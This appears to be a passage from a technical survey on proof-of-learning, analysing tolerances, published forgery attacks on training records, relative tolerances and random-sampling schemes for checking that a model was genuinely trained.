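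In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues measured the variation on current hardware by replaying honest training on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, ranging from an L4 to an RTX 5090 and an MI300X. The workloads were a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. They compared gradients instead of weights. The verifier computes the gradient on the same batch at its own endpoint and at the provider's recorded endpoint, then takes the difference. Honest differences were typically larger early in training than later, and the same held for stretches of 200 and 400 steps. They attribute the larger early differences to the higher loss at the start.

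They treat this as a convenience, since a tolerance calibrated on the noisy early steps will rarely reject an honest step later. But a tolerance wide enough for the first hundred steps is wider than necessary for all later steps, and a forger can exploit the excess.

### A smallest and a largest tolerance

Fang and colleagues prove two lemmas about what a good tolerance would have to satisfy at a given checkpoint. Let $g$ be the update that honest training produces from that checkpoint. It varies a little with the noise, around an average $\bar g$. The verifier accepts any update within a distance $\delta$ of $\bar g$. Suppose it wants to accept a share $\tau$ of honest updates, say 99.9 percent. The first lemma establishes that there is a smallest tolerance that achieves this:

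$$\Pr\big[\, \|g - \bar g\| \le \delta_{\min} \big] = \tau$$

With any tolerance below $\delta_{\min}$, the verifier accepts less than the target share $\tau$ of honest updates. To prove this, note that the accepted share rises continuously from 0 towards 1 as $\delta$ increases from zero. It must therefore reach $\tau$ at some $\delta$, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest value at which it does.

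The second lemma does the same for forged updates, $\hat g$. If the verifier is willing to accept at most a share $\lambda$ of them, there is a largest tolerance that keeps to this limit:

$$\Pr\big[\, \|\hat g - \bar g\| \le \delta_{\max} \big] = \lambda$$

A tolerance that meets both requirements exists only if $\delta_{\min} \le \delta_{\max}$, which is not guaranteed. Suppose the verifier wants to accept at least 99.9 percent of honest updates and at most 1 percent of forged ones. If the first requires a tolerance of at least 0.010 and the second a tolerance of at most 0.006, no tolerance meets both. The verifier must then reject more honest provers, accept more forgers or reduce the noise, for instance by shortening the checkpoint interval.

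The lemmas show that these limits exist but give no way to compute them. Fang and colleagues leave constructing the best tolerance as an open problem, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software. A verifier also doesn't know $\bar g$ and has only one noisy recomputation of its own. If the prover's and verifier's noise is independent and equally large, the distance between their results is typically about 1.4 times the distance of either one from the average.

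The second lemma has a harder problem because it treats forged updates as random draws from a fixed distribution, whereas a real forger picks updates that fit within the verifier's announced $\delta$. So a verifier can estimate $\lambda$ only for forgeries it has thought of.

### How false rejections add up

An honest prover has to pass every check. If the checks are independent and an honest update passes each with probability $p$, the whole record passes $n$ checks with probability

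$$\Pr[\text{accept}] = p^n$$

With $p = 0.999$ and 300 checks, an honest prover passes every check with probability $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$. A test that wrongly rejects one honest update in a thousand therefore rejects about one honest prover in four. The columns for 200 and 1,000 checks correspond to checking one and five updates per epoch in the ResNet-20 run.

| Chance that one honest check passes | 200 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
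|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.99999 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99% |

To accept 99 percent of honest provers after 300 checks, the verifier can afford about one false alarm in 30,000 checks.

Measured rates are well above that. In *OVIG*, the boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps rejected at most 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps (0.433 percent). A committee that drew 300 of those 3,000 steps at random would pick at least one of the 13 about three times in four. Su, Yao and colleagues therefore multiply the boundary by three before using it against attacks. With this margin, they saw no false rejections when they calibrated on one GPU and checked on another, in all nine combinations of three GPUs. Changing the dataset had a larger effect than changing the GPU. A boundary calibrated on a set of mathematics problems rejected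 1.1 percent of honest stretches from a set of general instructions. At that rate, only about 4 percent of honest provers would pass 300 independent checks.

The verifier could also repeat a failed check on another machine before rejecting the record. This reduces the error rate by less than squaring it would, because the second attempt redraws only the verifier's noise, and the prover's noise is already fixed in the recorded checkpoint. If the failures have a common cause, such as a chip that the calibration left out, they will cluster and the formula will no longer apply.

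### A calibration procedure

Jia and colleagues want the verifier to calibrate before checking starts, separately for each combination of hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpoint interval and training settings. The following procedure draws on their approach, the method in *OVIG*, and Fang and colleagues' case for separate tolerances.

1. **Fix the terms.** The verifier settles the checkpoint interval, the measure of distance, the permitted chips and library versions, and the number of checks $n$. It also decides what share $A$ of honest provers it wants to accept, and calculates the pass rate $p = A^{1/n}$ that each check then needs.

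2. **Collect honest stretches from the whole run.** The verifier trains a comparable model itself and saves checkpoints from the start, from the end and from either side of every change in the learning rate. If a full run is too expensive, it can start from some of the prover's checkpoints and compare its own recomputations with one another. It should then treat unusually noisy stretches with suspicion, since a forger could choose unstable settings in order to obtain a generous tolerance.

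3. **Recompute each stretch on every permitted chip.** All seeds, batches and optimizer states stay the same, so that only hardware and software vary. Repeating a stretch on the same chip also shows how much the noise changes from one run to the next.

4. **Set a tolerance for each stage of training.** The verifier takes the largest distance between any two honest results at that stage and multiplies it by a safety factor. *OVIG* uses a factor of three and, instead of one overall distance, compares percentiles of the differences across individual gradient entries, since a single total can hide a large change to a few of them. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking the outputs of neural networks, goes further and sets a tolerance for each operation inside the network. A verifier can also tie the tolerance to the size of the update.

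5. **Test it on honest stretches that played no part in the calibration.** If none of $m$ independent stretches fails, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate is below about $3/m$. Confirming a rate of one in 30,000 directly would take some 90,000 stretches, which is out of the question for a large model, so in practice the verifier relies on the safety factor.

6. **Test it on deliberate cheating.** The verifier skips part of a batch, reuses an old gradient or trains at lower precision than declared, and measures how far the result lands from the honest one. If these distances overlap with the honest noise, the verifier shortens the checkpoint interval or permits fewer kinds of chip, and calibrates again.

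7. **Publish the tolerances before the prover starts training.** In *OVIG*, the model owner records the boundary on a blockchain at this point, and the committee can check how the owner arrived at it. Neither side can then adjust the boundary to suit a particular record.

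## Why a fixed tolerance accepts forged records, and tolerances that scale with the update

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model, and argued this separately for each forgery method they considered. A forger who works backwards from the stolen weights must compute at least one gradient per step to check a candidate answer, which is as much computation as an honest step takes. Longer backward steps would save work, but when Jia and colleagues tried them on LeNet-5, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, the reproduction error climbed within a few steps at learning rates above 0.0001. A forger who joins the record of a short honest run to the stolen model leaves one jump about as long as the reference distance, which stands out among the largest updates. A forger who adds a loss term that pulls towards the stolen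 weights has to declare that term, and the stolen weights with it, in the settings.

The requirement on how much work a forgery must take also covers records that pass the check with invalid updates. The only such record the paper tests is the one with the single large jump, so these arguments don't rule out a record in which every update is invalid but small.

### What the comparison leaves out

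Write $g = W_{t+k} - W_t$ for the recorded update and $g' = W'_{t+k} - W_t$ for the verifier's recomputation of it. Both start from the same checkpoint, so the distance between the two end points equals the distance between the two updates, and the test becomes

$$\|g - g'\| \le \delta$$

This condition does not account for the size of the update. In ordinary training, $g$ and $g'$ are much longer than $\delta$, so they can be this close together only if they point in nearly the same direction, and the test works. But the distance between two vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths, so if neither update is longer than $\delta/2$, the record passes even if the updates point in opposite directions.

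Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, give a formal description of an honest record that makes the problem easy to see. In the notation used here it comes to

$$W_{t+k} = W_t + \Delta_t + z_t, \qquad \|z_t\| \le B$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the update that training produces and $z_t$ is hardware noise of at most size $B$. A record in which $\Delta_t$ is practically zero also satisfies this equation. Training then contributes nothing, and the supposed noise carries the weights all the way from the random start to the stolen model.

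Whether the noise allowance is large enough for that depends on the number of updates. A record with $N$ updates allows a total error of up to $N\delta$. The verifier can compare this total with the distance between the first and last checkpoints, which is presumably of the same order as the reference distance. The table shows the total for a 78,000-step run, with both quantities as multiples of the reference distance.

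| Checkpoint interval $k$ | Updates $N$ | Tolerance $\delta$ | Total allowance $N\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 0.008 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 780 | 0.1 | 78 |
| 10 | 7,800 | 0.01 | 78 |
| 10 | 7,800 | 0.008 | 62 |

In every row, the allowances add up to more than the distance between two unrelated models. Reducing the interval and the tolerance by the same factor doesn't change the total. At $k = 10$, the tolerance would have to be below about 0.00013 to bring the total under 1, but Jia and colleagues measured honest errors of 0.001 for single steps. The missing seed for the random cropping inflates that figure, so honest errors in a less noisy setup might be small enough for such a tolerance. A forger can also raise the total by claiming a longer run, unless the verifier limits the number of steps.

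### The first attack and the dispute about its settings

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) published the first successful forgery in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the forged record contains checkpoints that lie close together and training images altered so that training on them hardly changes the weights. The verifier recomputes a tiny update, compares it with the tiny update in the record and accepts.

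Zhang and colleagues also described a more ambitious version, in which altered pictures push the weights to those of the stolen model in one update. They didn't evaluate it because they had trouble getting the search for such pictures to converge. Fang and colleagues couldn't make it work either. They explain the failure by noting that a CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of 270,000 numbers that can take almost any value. This comparison is a little unfair, since a batch of 128 pictures contains about 393,000 numbers. The two groups' failed attempts seem to be better evidence than this count that the attack is difficult.

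The dispute is about which settings allow the attack with small updates to work. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures of 100 kinds of object, Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint interval $k$ of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, and the forged record passed. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack no longer converged. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that training programs add small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so even a perfect prediction leaves a little loss and therefore a gradient. The altered pictures can shrink the update but can't reduce it to zero, and a tight enough tolerance exposes what remains. Fang and colleagues conclude that a verifier can prevent this attack by demanding a short interval, and that Zhang and colleagues were wrong to let the forger choose $k$.

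Zhang and colleagues' interval of 100 steps was not lax by the standards of the original protocol, since Jia and colleagues had found one checkpoint per epoch, or 390 steps, sufficient. Jia and colleagues' 2021 paper also lists the interval, $k$, among the inputs to the prover's procedure for creating a record, and it discusses the choice of $k$ mostly in terms of how much storage the prover needs. It is therefore easy to read the 2021 paper as letting the prover set the interval, although the cleverhans post calls this a misunderstanding.

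The post's second objection is that even the honest records in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had reproduction errors about ten times smaller than Jia and colleagues had measured. The post reports seeing errors that small only when a record was created and checked on the same machine, and raises the suspicion that Zhang and colleagues did this too. Using the verifier's own machine gives a forger an advantage that real forgers would rarely have. The suspicion couldn't be tested because the post was written without access to the code for the attack at the time.

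Some of Fang and colleagues' criticism of Zhang and colleagues' attack is inconsistent. They object that the forger knows the tolerance, yet they grant the forger the same knowledge in their own threat model. They also say the attack fails on CIFAR-100 at a tolerance of about 0.01, but they report a comparison in which their reimplementation passes on both datasets at 0.008, a tighter tolerance. These two statements are consistent only if the comparison used an interval longer than ten steps.

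The objection about cost is more serious. Fang and colleagues count in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once to get its output. Computing a gradient takes about two more, so an honest training step costs three. They estimate that Zhang and colleagues' attack takes at least

$$(43\,n + 1)\,k$$

forward passes per update, where $n$ is the number of rounds spent adjusting the pictures. Honest training takes $3k$. By this estimate, a forged record with as many steps as the original costs more than 14 times as much as honest training, even with a single round. A faster variant of the attack takes $43n + 1$ forward passes per update whatever the interval. At $k = 100$, this is cheaper than the honest 300 as long as $n$ is at most 6. Fang and colleagues nevertheless accept Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion, that forging can cost less than training.

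### Forged records that pass a check of every update

The cleverhans post ended by suggesting that the protocol could deal with these weaknesses by publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, since the attack needs real pictures to alter. All four of its authors also co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, which presents an attack that needs no training data.

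This attack exploits the prover's freedom to declare the training settings. The verifier recomputes each update with the declared learning rate, and if that rate is close to zero, the weights hardly move whichever batch it uses. If the recorded checkpoints are also very close together, the recorded and recomputed updates are both far shorter than the tolerance, so the comparison succeeds. This shows that the declared settings lead from one checkpoint to roughly the next, but not that anyone trained the model with them, a limit already noted in the post.

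Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, in records covering 200 epochs, and repeated each experiment five times. They assumed the most demanding verifier, one who recomputes every update in the record, and set the tolerance to 0.008 times the reference distance. Every update passed by a wide margin. The errors were consistently smaller than those from Zhang and colleagues' attack, and more than ten times smaller on CIFAR-100.

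The forger does about one arithmetic operation per weight for each update. A forward pass uses every weight at least once, so Fang and colleagues count forging an update as at most one forward pass of computation. At $k = 10$, an honest update takes 30 forward passes. Forging therefore takes at most about a thirtieth of the computation of training, and at $k = 100$ at most a three-hundredth. This violates the requirement that forging take at least as much computation as training.

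Lowering the tolerance doesn't help, because the forger can always make the updates smaller still, while the verifier starts to reject honest provers once the tolerance falls below the hardware noise. Checking more updates doesn't help either, since Fang and colleagues' verifier already checks all of them. (Their separate attack on top-Q selection works differently, by hiding invalid updates among those that the verifier skips.)

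The attack also casts doubt on a suggestion by Jia and colleagues to set $\delta$ to the average size of a few gradient updates. If the prover saves a checkpoint after every step, a checkpoint identical to the previous one passes whenever the verifier's recomputed update is smaller than that average. A verifier using this rule therefore couldn't reliably tell whether the model had been trained between checkpoints.

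### Signs in the learning rates and update sizes

A record forged in this way has several odd features that a verifier can check for without a better tolerance. The most obvious is a learning rate that stays near zero throughout the run, which could hardly have trained a network from random weights. Simply requiring a minimum rate at every step would reject some honest provers, because many training runs start with a rate near zero, raise it over the first few thousand steps and lower it again at the end.

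The verifier can put this in numbers. With plain gradient descent, the weights can't travel further than the sum of the individual steps, so

$$\|W_T - W_0\| \le \sum_{t} \eta_t \,\|\nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t\|$$

Suppose the first and last checkpoints are 70 apart, about the reference distance for ResNet-20, and the record lists a constant learning rate of one millionth over 78,000 steps. The gradients would need an average length of about 900. At a more ordinary rate of 0.01, an average of 0.09 would be enough. The verifier can compute the gradient at a few checkpoints and see which figure is closer. The same idea applies to momentum and Adam with a different formula, because the optimizer's rule still limits how far the weights can move in one step.

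Adding up the errors provides another check. Each error $g - g'$ in a forged record is small, but together the errors have to cover the distance that training didn't. Over the whole record,

$$\sum (g - g') = (W_T - W_0) - \sum g'$$

If the recomputed updates $g'$ are practically zero, the errors must sum to the whole difference between the first checkpoint and the last. In an honest record, the errors should mostly cancel. The sum of 200 unrelated errors of equal size is typically about 14 times as long as one of them, while the sum of 200 such errors in the same direction is 200 times as long. The verifier would need to calibrate a check on this sum as well, since a systematic difference between two kinds of chip could also make honest errors point in the same direction.

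The checkpoints may also lie along a suspiciously straight line, but Fang and colleagues warn against relying on this. Any path with short enough steps passes the fixed tolerance, so a forger can easily avoid a straight one.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues look for traces of the training data in the checkpoints. Their verifier starts with a small set of artificial images and adjusts them until training on them roughly reproduces stretches of the recorded run. It then trains three new networks on these images alone and tests how well they classify real ones. Checkpoints from honest training contain information about the data, so the new networks should learn something useful from the artificial images. When the learning rate is close to zero, the data barely affect the checkpoints, so the verifier can recover little information about the data.

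They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three networks, the largest of them ResNet-34. In their largest sets of artificial pictures, the pictures recovered from the honest record gave between 1.19 and 9 times the accuracy of those recovered from the record with tiny learning rates. The gap was widest for the largest network on the harder dataset. With fewer artificial pictures the method became unreliable, and for a simple network on CIFAR-10 it ranked some other forgeries above the honest record. The method also picks the best of several competing records, which suits an ownership dispute but not an audit, where the developer submits the only record.

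### A tolerance relative to the update

Fang and colleagues propose a more direct repair. They replace the constant $\delta$ with a fraction $\alpha$ of the update's own length, taking the shorter of the recorded and the recomputed update:

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \min\big(\|g\|, \|g'\|\big)$$

Shrinking both updates a thousandfold now shrinks the tolerance a thousandfold too, so the forger gains nothing by it. Two updates with unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space of 270,000 dimensions, so the distance between them is at least 1.41 times the length of the shorter one, and they fail the test with $\alpha = 1$ at any size. The record also fails if the declared learning rate makes the recomputed update much shorter than the recorded one, because the error is then nearly as long as the recorded update, while the tolerance is only as long as the recomputed one.

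The relative tolerance also limits how far the directions may differ. Fang and colleagues prove that for any angle there is an $\alpha$ that keeps the two updates within it. The exact relation follows from the law of cosines. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the updates and $r \ge 1$ the length of the longer one divided by that of the shorter one. Dividing the squared condition by the square of the shorter length gives

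$$1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta < \alpha^2$$

which rearranges to

$$\cos\theta > \frac{r}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha^2}{2r}$$

For $r \ge 1$, the right-hand side only grows as $r$ increases, so the condition is loosest when both updates have the same length. Setting $r = 1$ gives

$$\cos\theta > 1 - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}$$

The lengths can't differ much either, because the longer update has to be less than $1 + \alpha$ times as long as the shorter one.

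| $\alpha$ | Upper limit on the angle | Upper limit on the ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 2 |
| 0.5 | 29° | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.57° | 1.01 |

A match within 60 degrees is very unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions, but it's a weak requirement for an honest recomputation. Two different batches of similar data may well move the weights in directions less than 60 degrees apart, especially early in training, when the network learns the same basic things from almost any batch. A verifier who wants to detect a swapped batch needs a much smaller $\alpha$.

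There is a further problem with using $\alpha = 1$ as a straight replacement for the fixed tolerance. Ordinary updates are much longer than $\delta$, so an error as long as the update is far larger than anything the old rule would have accepted. For such updates the repair loosens the check. The verifier can avoid this by applying both limits:

$$\|g - g'\| < \min\big(\delta,\; \alpha\|g\|,\; \alpha\|g'\|\big)$$

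This takes no extra recomputation, because the verifier already has both updates.

### How the relative tolerance performed, and where it fails

In an appendix, Fang and colleagues repeated their experiments with $\alpha = 1$ in place of the fixed tolerance. The reproduction errors now consistently exceeded the tolerance, both for their own forged records and for those made with Zhang and colleagues' attack, so the verifier would reject both. They also checked that the new rule doesn't reject honest provers merely for taking small steps. A model they trained honestly at a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

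These results are encouraging, but both attacks were built to exploit the fixed tolerance, and a forger who knew about the relative tolerance would try something else. *OPFL* (2026), a scheme for checking federated learning (where many parties contribute updates to one model), uses a more demanding test that optimizes a separate attack against each verification rule. Such an attack on the relative tolerance would need data that push the weights in roughly a chosen direction. The failed attempts at Zhang and colleagues' more ambitious attack suggest that this is hard. However, with $\alpha = 1$ the forger only has to come within 60 degrees of that direction, which is presumably much easier than matching it exactly.

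Fang and colleagues don't claim that their rule is optimal. Like the noise in an update's length, the noise in its direction depends on the chips and libraries, so $\alpha$ needs calibrating too. They tested the rule on two small image classifiers, so it is unclear how it would behave on a language model trained with Adam. Later authors still treat forgery as an unsolved problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites both attack papers and lists forgery-resistant proof-of-learning as a problem for future research. Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vulnerability "has not been fixed yet", but they didn't discuss the relative tolerance.

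The rule has most trouble with honest updates so small that the noise rivals them. Part of the noise shrinks along with the update, but part of it doesn't. If the error is roughly $\rho\|g\| + \varepsilon_0$, where $\rho$ is the proportional part and $\varepsilon_0$ the constant part, an honest update passes only if

$$\|g\| > \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\alpha - \rho}$$

Rounding in the stored checkpoints contributes to $\varepsilon_0$. The finished ResNet-20 weights have a length of 55.5, and storing them as 16-bit numbers shifts them by a total of about 0.01. This shift is negligible compared with a reference distance of 71.5, but not compared with a small update. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.01$, an honest update has to be longer than about 0.11 to pass. If training moves every weight by less than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers, rounding may produce two identical checkpoints.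 The recorded update and the tolerance are then both zero, and the honest prover fails.

Adding a small constant to the tolerance for such cases would bring back the original flaw with 16-bit checkpoints, since an allowance of 0.01 for each of 7,800 updates adds up to 78, more than the reference distance. With 32-bit checkpoints, rounding shifts the weights by only about a millionth, and the same sum comes to roughly 0.01, which is harmless as long as other noise doesn't require a larger constant. A prover who expects a relative check should therefore store full-precision weights, even though they take twice the space. The verifier can also recompute several neighbouring stretches as one, so that the update grows while the rounding error stays about the same. Hardware noise grows over the longer stretch too, so the verifier has to calibrate $\alpha$ for the length it recomputes.

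## Choosing which updates to recompute

A good tolerance, fixed or relative, can expose an invalid update only if the verifier recomputes it. The verifier saves work only by skipping some updates, and a forger who can predict which ones can place the invalid updates among them.

### Checking the largest updates first

The verifier in Jia and colleagues' protocol recomputes the $Q$ largest updates of each epoch, a rule known as top-Q selection. Updates from honest training tend to be small, because trainers keep the learning rate low enough not to overshoot. A forger who takes shortcuts tends to produce large ones, by training at a high learning rate for a few epochs or by joining pieces of unrelated runs.

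Jia and colleagues tested the second shortcut. They used a finished model as the stolen one and trained it for one more epoch to produce a valid record of the end of a training run. For the beginning, they trained a second network of the same architecture from random weights. When the two records are joined, the only invalid update is the jump from the second network to the stolen model. With a checkpoint after every step, this jump was far larger than any valid update, so the verifier would find it with $Q = 1$, which means recomputing 200 steps, one per epoch. If it picked 200 steps at random instead, its chance of finding the jump would be 1 in 390.

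With $Q = 5$, $k = 10$ and 390 steps per epoch, top-Q selection repeats 50 steps out of 390, or about 13 percent of the training. Over the whole ResNet-20 run, the verifier recomputes 1,000 of the 7,800 updates. If checkpoints are as far apart as one per epoch, each epoch has only one update, so even $Q = 1$ repeats the whole run. The verifier needs every checkpoint to rank the updates, which for a large model can mean petabytes of data. Choosing updates at random requires only the checkpoints at either end of each chosen update.

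### How a prover can steer the selection

Jia and colleagues warned that a prover who knows $Q$ could make $Q$ valid but unusually large updates in every epoch, and the verifier would then pick those. Fang and colleagues showed that this works against a verifier with $Q = 5$. Their forged records for ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 contained five large valid updates per epoch, and the rest were invalid updates that took little compute to produce. The verifier picked the valid updates every time. A relative tolerance doesn't help, because the verifier never recomputes the invalid updates.

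By Fang and colleagues' formula, forging an epoch of 39 updates with $k = 10$ takes an average of just under five forward passes per update, about 16 percent of the 30 that honest training takes. Almost all of this computation goes into the valid updates, which are the ones the verifier recomputes. Forging therefore takes about as much computation as checking, and raising $Q$ increases both. The forger would need as much computation as an honest trainer only if the verifier repeated the whole run.

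Besides a larger $Q$, Jia and colleagues suggested measuring the model's accuracy from time to time, since very large updates would probably damage it. This takes little compute, but a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of fraud because honest runs can be unstable too. Later schemes have instead taken up their other suggestion, to recompute some randomly chosen updates as well.

### What a sound sample would need

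Fang and colleagues define the kind of sample that would make partial checking as good as full checking. They call a subset $R$ of the updates representative if

$$\exists\, i:\ \|g_i - g'_i\| > \delta_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \exists\, j \in R:\ \|g_j - g'_j\| > \delta_j$$

In words, if any update in the record is invalid, at least one update in $R$ is also invalid. A verifier who finds no invalid update in $R$ can therefore accept the whole record. The set of all updates trivially meets this definition, so the question is whether the verifier can find a smaller set with less computation than checking every update would take.

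Nobody knows how to choose a subset of updates that would be enough to verify the whole training run. According to Fang and colleagues, such a subset would need updates without which training could not have reached the final model, or updates that could not exist if earlier ones were wrong. Researchers who study optimizers have worked on similar questions without settling them. A selection rule would at least have to account for how updates depend on one another, which top-Q selection doesn't do because it picks updates by their individual sizes.

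The joined record has only one invalid update, so a representative subset must include that update. The forger can put the join almost anywhere, because each of the other updates starts from its own recorded checkpoint and remains valid. A rule that always produced a representative subset would therefore have to locate the join before the verifier had recomputed anything.

Statistics that are easy to compute don't seem to provide such a rule. Nguyen and colleagues had a verifier compare figures such as the loss and the size of the gradient at every step with those from its own reference run. This comparison clearly revealed strong tampering with the gradients. But when a fabricated run copied its statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors they tried flagged it as more suspicious than an honest run, and only recomputation exposed it. They tested small networks, with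 at most 500,000 parameters.

### The mathematics of random checks

If the verifier picks updates at random, the forger may know the method and the number of checks without knowing where they will fall. Suppose a share $f$ of the updates is invalid. One random check misses them with probability $1 - f$, and $m$ independent checks all miss with probability $(1-f)^m$, so the verifier finds at least one with probability

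$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^m$$

The table applies this to the 7,800 updates of the ResNet-20 run, assuming that every invalid update fails when the verifier recomputes it. A verifier that checks 300 updates repeats about 4 percent of the training.

| Share of updates that is invalid | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| A single update | 1% | 4% | 12% |

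The formula allows the verifier to draw the same update twice. A sensible verifier doesn't, and with $b$ invalid updates among $N$ the exact probability is then

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-b}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

*ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced language-model fine-tuning, draws its steps this way. The difference is small unless the checks cover a large part of the record. For a single invalid update, the exact probability is $m/N$, the share of updates that the verifier recomputes.

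Under the first formula, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. To find at least one invalid update with 95 percent probability, the verifier needs about $3/f$ checks. If 1 percent of the updates are invalid, 300 checks are enough whether the record has 7,800 updates or 7.8 million. This suits the original purpose of proof-of-learning. A forger who wants to save half of the computation has to leave about half of the updates invalid, and ten checks would expose that 99.9 percent of the time.

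Random checks are much less likely to find an invalid update when there are only a few. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which analyses audits of private records in general, gives the example of an auditor who checks 10 percent of the items. The auditor finds at least one bad item more than 99 percent of the time when there are fifty, but only 10 percent of the time when there is one.

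For the same amount of computation, short checkpoint intervals are much better at exposing skipped steps. Suppose a forger skips 780 consecutive steps, which is 1 percent of the run, and the verifier repeats 4 percent. With a checkpoint every 10 steps ($k = 10$), the gap covers 78 updates, and the verifier makes 300 checks and finds the gap 95 percent of the time. With one checkpoint per epoch, the gap covers two updates, and the verifier can check only eight of the 200 updates and finds the gap about 8 percent of the time. The shorter interval requires storing 39 times as many checkpoints.

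More checks also produce more false alarms, and allowing one failure is only a partial remedy. Suppose honest updates fail once in a thousand times and the verifier makes 300 checks. Allowing one failure would raise the share of honest provers accepted from 74 to 96 percent, but it would lower the chance of exposing a record with 1 percent invalid updates from 95 to 80 percent. It would also let a record with a single invalid update pass nearly every time.

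### Drawing after the prover has committed

All of these figures depend on the prover fixing the record before anyone knows which updates the verifier will check. *OVIG* combines the provider's published hashes with a public random value that didn't exist when the provider published them, such as the hash of a later block on a blockchain. The result determines which stretches the committee replays.

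The later random value is essential. If the selection depended only on the prover's hashes, the prover could compute it in advance, change an irrelevant detail of the record and try again until the selection missed every invalid update. With 1 percent of updates invalid and 300 checks, this would take about 20 attempts on average, and each attempt would require little more than hashing.

The timing matters within a run too. Nguyen and colleagues draw segments epoch by epoch to save storage. They point out that if the total number of draws is fixed, a prover who counts them as they are revealed will know after the last one that nobody will check the remaining epochs. Drawing a set number from every epoch avoids this problem.

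The detection probabilities in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* hold only if the auditor treats a missing item as a failure. Otherwise, a prover could escape detection by claiming that a disk had failed whenever an invalid update was selected.

A commitment doesn't replace the checks, because a provider can hash invented checkpoints as easily as real ones. *ReplayAudit* states that a valid hash doesn't certify that anyone carried out the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), another scheme for auditing fine-tuning, seems too generous in treating the existence of commitments as proof that training took place, at least against a provider who runs too few epochs or returns the original model.

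### Combining the two methods

Random and largest-first selection miss different kinds of fraud. Random selection will probably miss a single large invalid update, which largest-first selection finds immediately. Largest-first selection misses small invalid updates no matter how many there are, but random selection finds them easily if there are many.

Recomputing both the longest updates and a random sample makes it harder to hide a stolen model. To connect an unrelated run to the stolen weights, a forger needs invalid updates that together cover roughly the reference distance. If the verifier recomputes every update longer than 1 percent of that distance, the forger needs at least 100 shorter invalid updates. These make up 1.3 percent of the record, so 300 random checks have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them.

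The verifier should check every update above a length limit instead of a fixed number per epoch. If it checks only the five largest, a prover can fill those places with large valid updates so that smaller invalid ones go unchecked. The limit has to vary over the run, since honest updates may be longer at the start. A prover could also submit many long updates just to make the verifier do extra work, so the verifier should be able to charge for it.

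Suppose that 200 updates in an ordinary record exceed the limit, an average of one per epoch. The verifier recomputes these and 300 others chosen at random, for a total of 500 updates, or 6.4 percent of the training. Top-Q selection with $Q = 5$ recomputes twice as many. The table shows how often each method exposes four kinds of fraud, where "small" means neither among the five largest updates of an epoch nor over the limit.

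| Fraud | Top-Q, $Q = 5$ (1,000 checks) | Random (300 checks) | Length limit and random (500 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long jump between unrelated runs | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Five large valid updates per epoch, the other 34 small and invalid | 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 78 small invalid updates | 0% | 95% | 96% |
| One small invalid update | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The 100 percent figures for the long jump assume that the forger hasn't hidden it from top-Q selection behind larger valid updates. With a length limit, hiding it that way doesn't work.

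None of the three methods is good at catching a single small invalid update. A model thief gains little from one, because it covers so little of the distance to the stolen weights. A developer who wants to hide something from an auditor may need only one, especially when the interval is so long that one update covers a thousand steps.

Repeated audits help if the same party cheats every time. If an audit has a 26 percent chance of catching the fraud in each job, the chance of catching it at least once in ten jobs is 95 percent. If the chance is 4 percent per job, it takes about 76 jobs to reach 95 percent.

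### Groups of verifiers

So far there has been one verifier, and everyone has trusted it. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, describe a blockchain whose participants train models for paying customers and check one another's work. Each participant locks up a deposit, and a hash that nobody can predict sorts them into groups. In the simulated version, a group has 20 provers and five verifiers, and an average job has 1,000 stages. When a prover finishes, each verifier independently draws ten stages and repeats them, so together they repeat about 5 percent of the job. The record passes only if every stage passes. If one verifier finds a bad stage, the others recompute that stage as well. (They compare hashes, so they need the results to match exactly.)

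With 50 checks in total, a prover who skips 10 percent of the stages gets caught 99.5 percent of the time, and one who skips 1 percent gets caught 39 percent of the time. Separate draws also give some protection against corrupt verifiers. If four of the five verifiers approve everything, the fifth still has a 65 percent chance of finding a bad stage when 10 percent are bad, but it needs the others to confirm the result. If a third of all participants collude, they make up all five verifiers in about one of every 243 groups. Colluders could improve these odds by joining in large numbers while few others do. Cao and colleagues rely on the cost of the deposits to discourage this.

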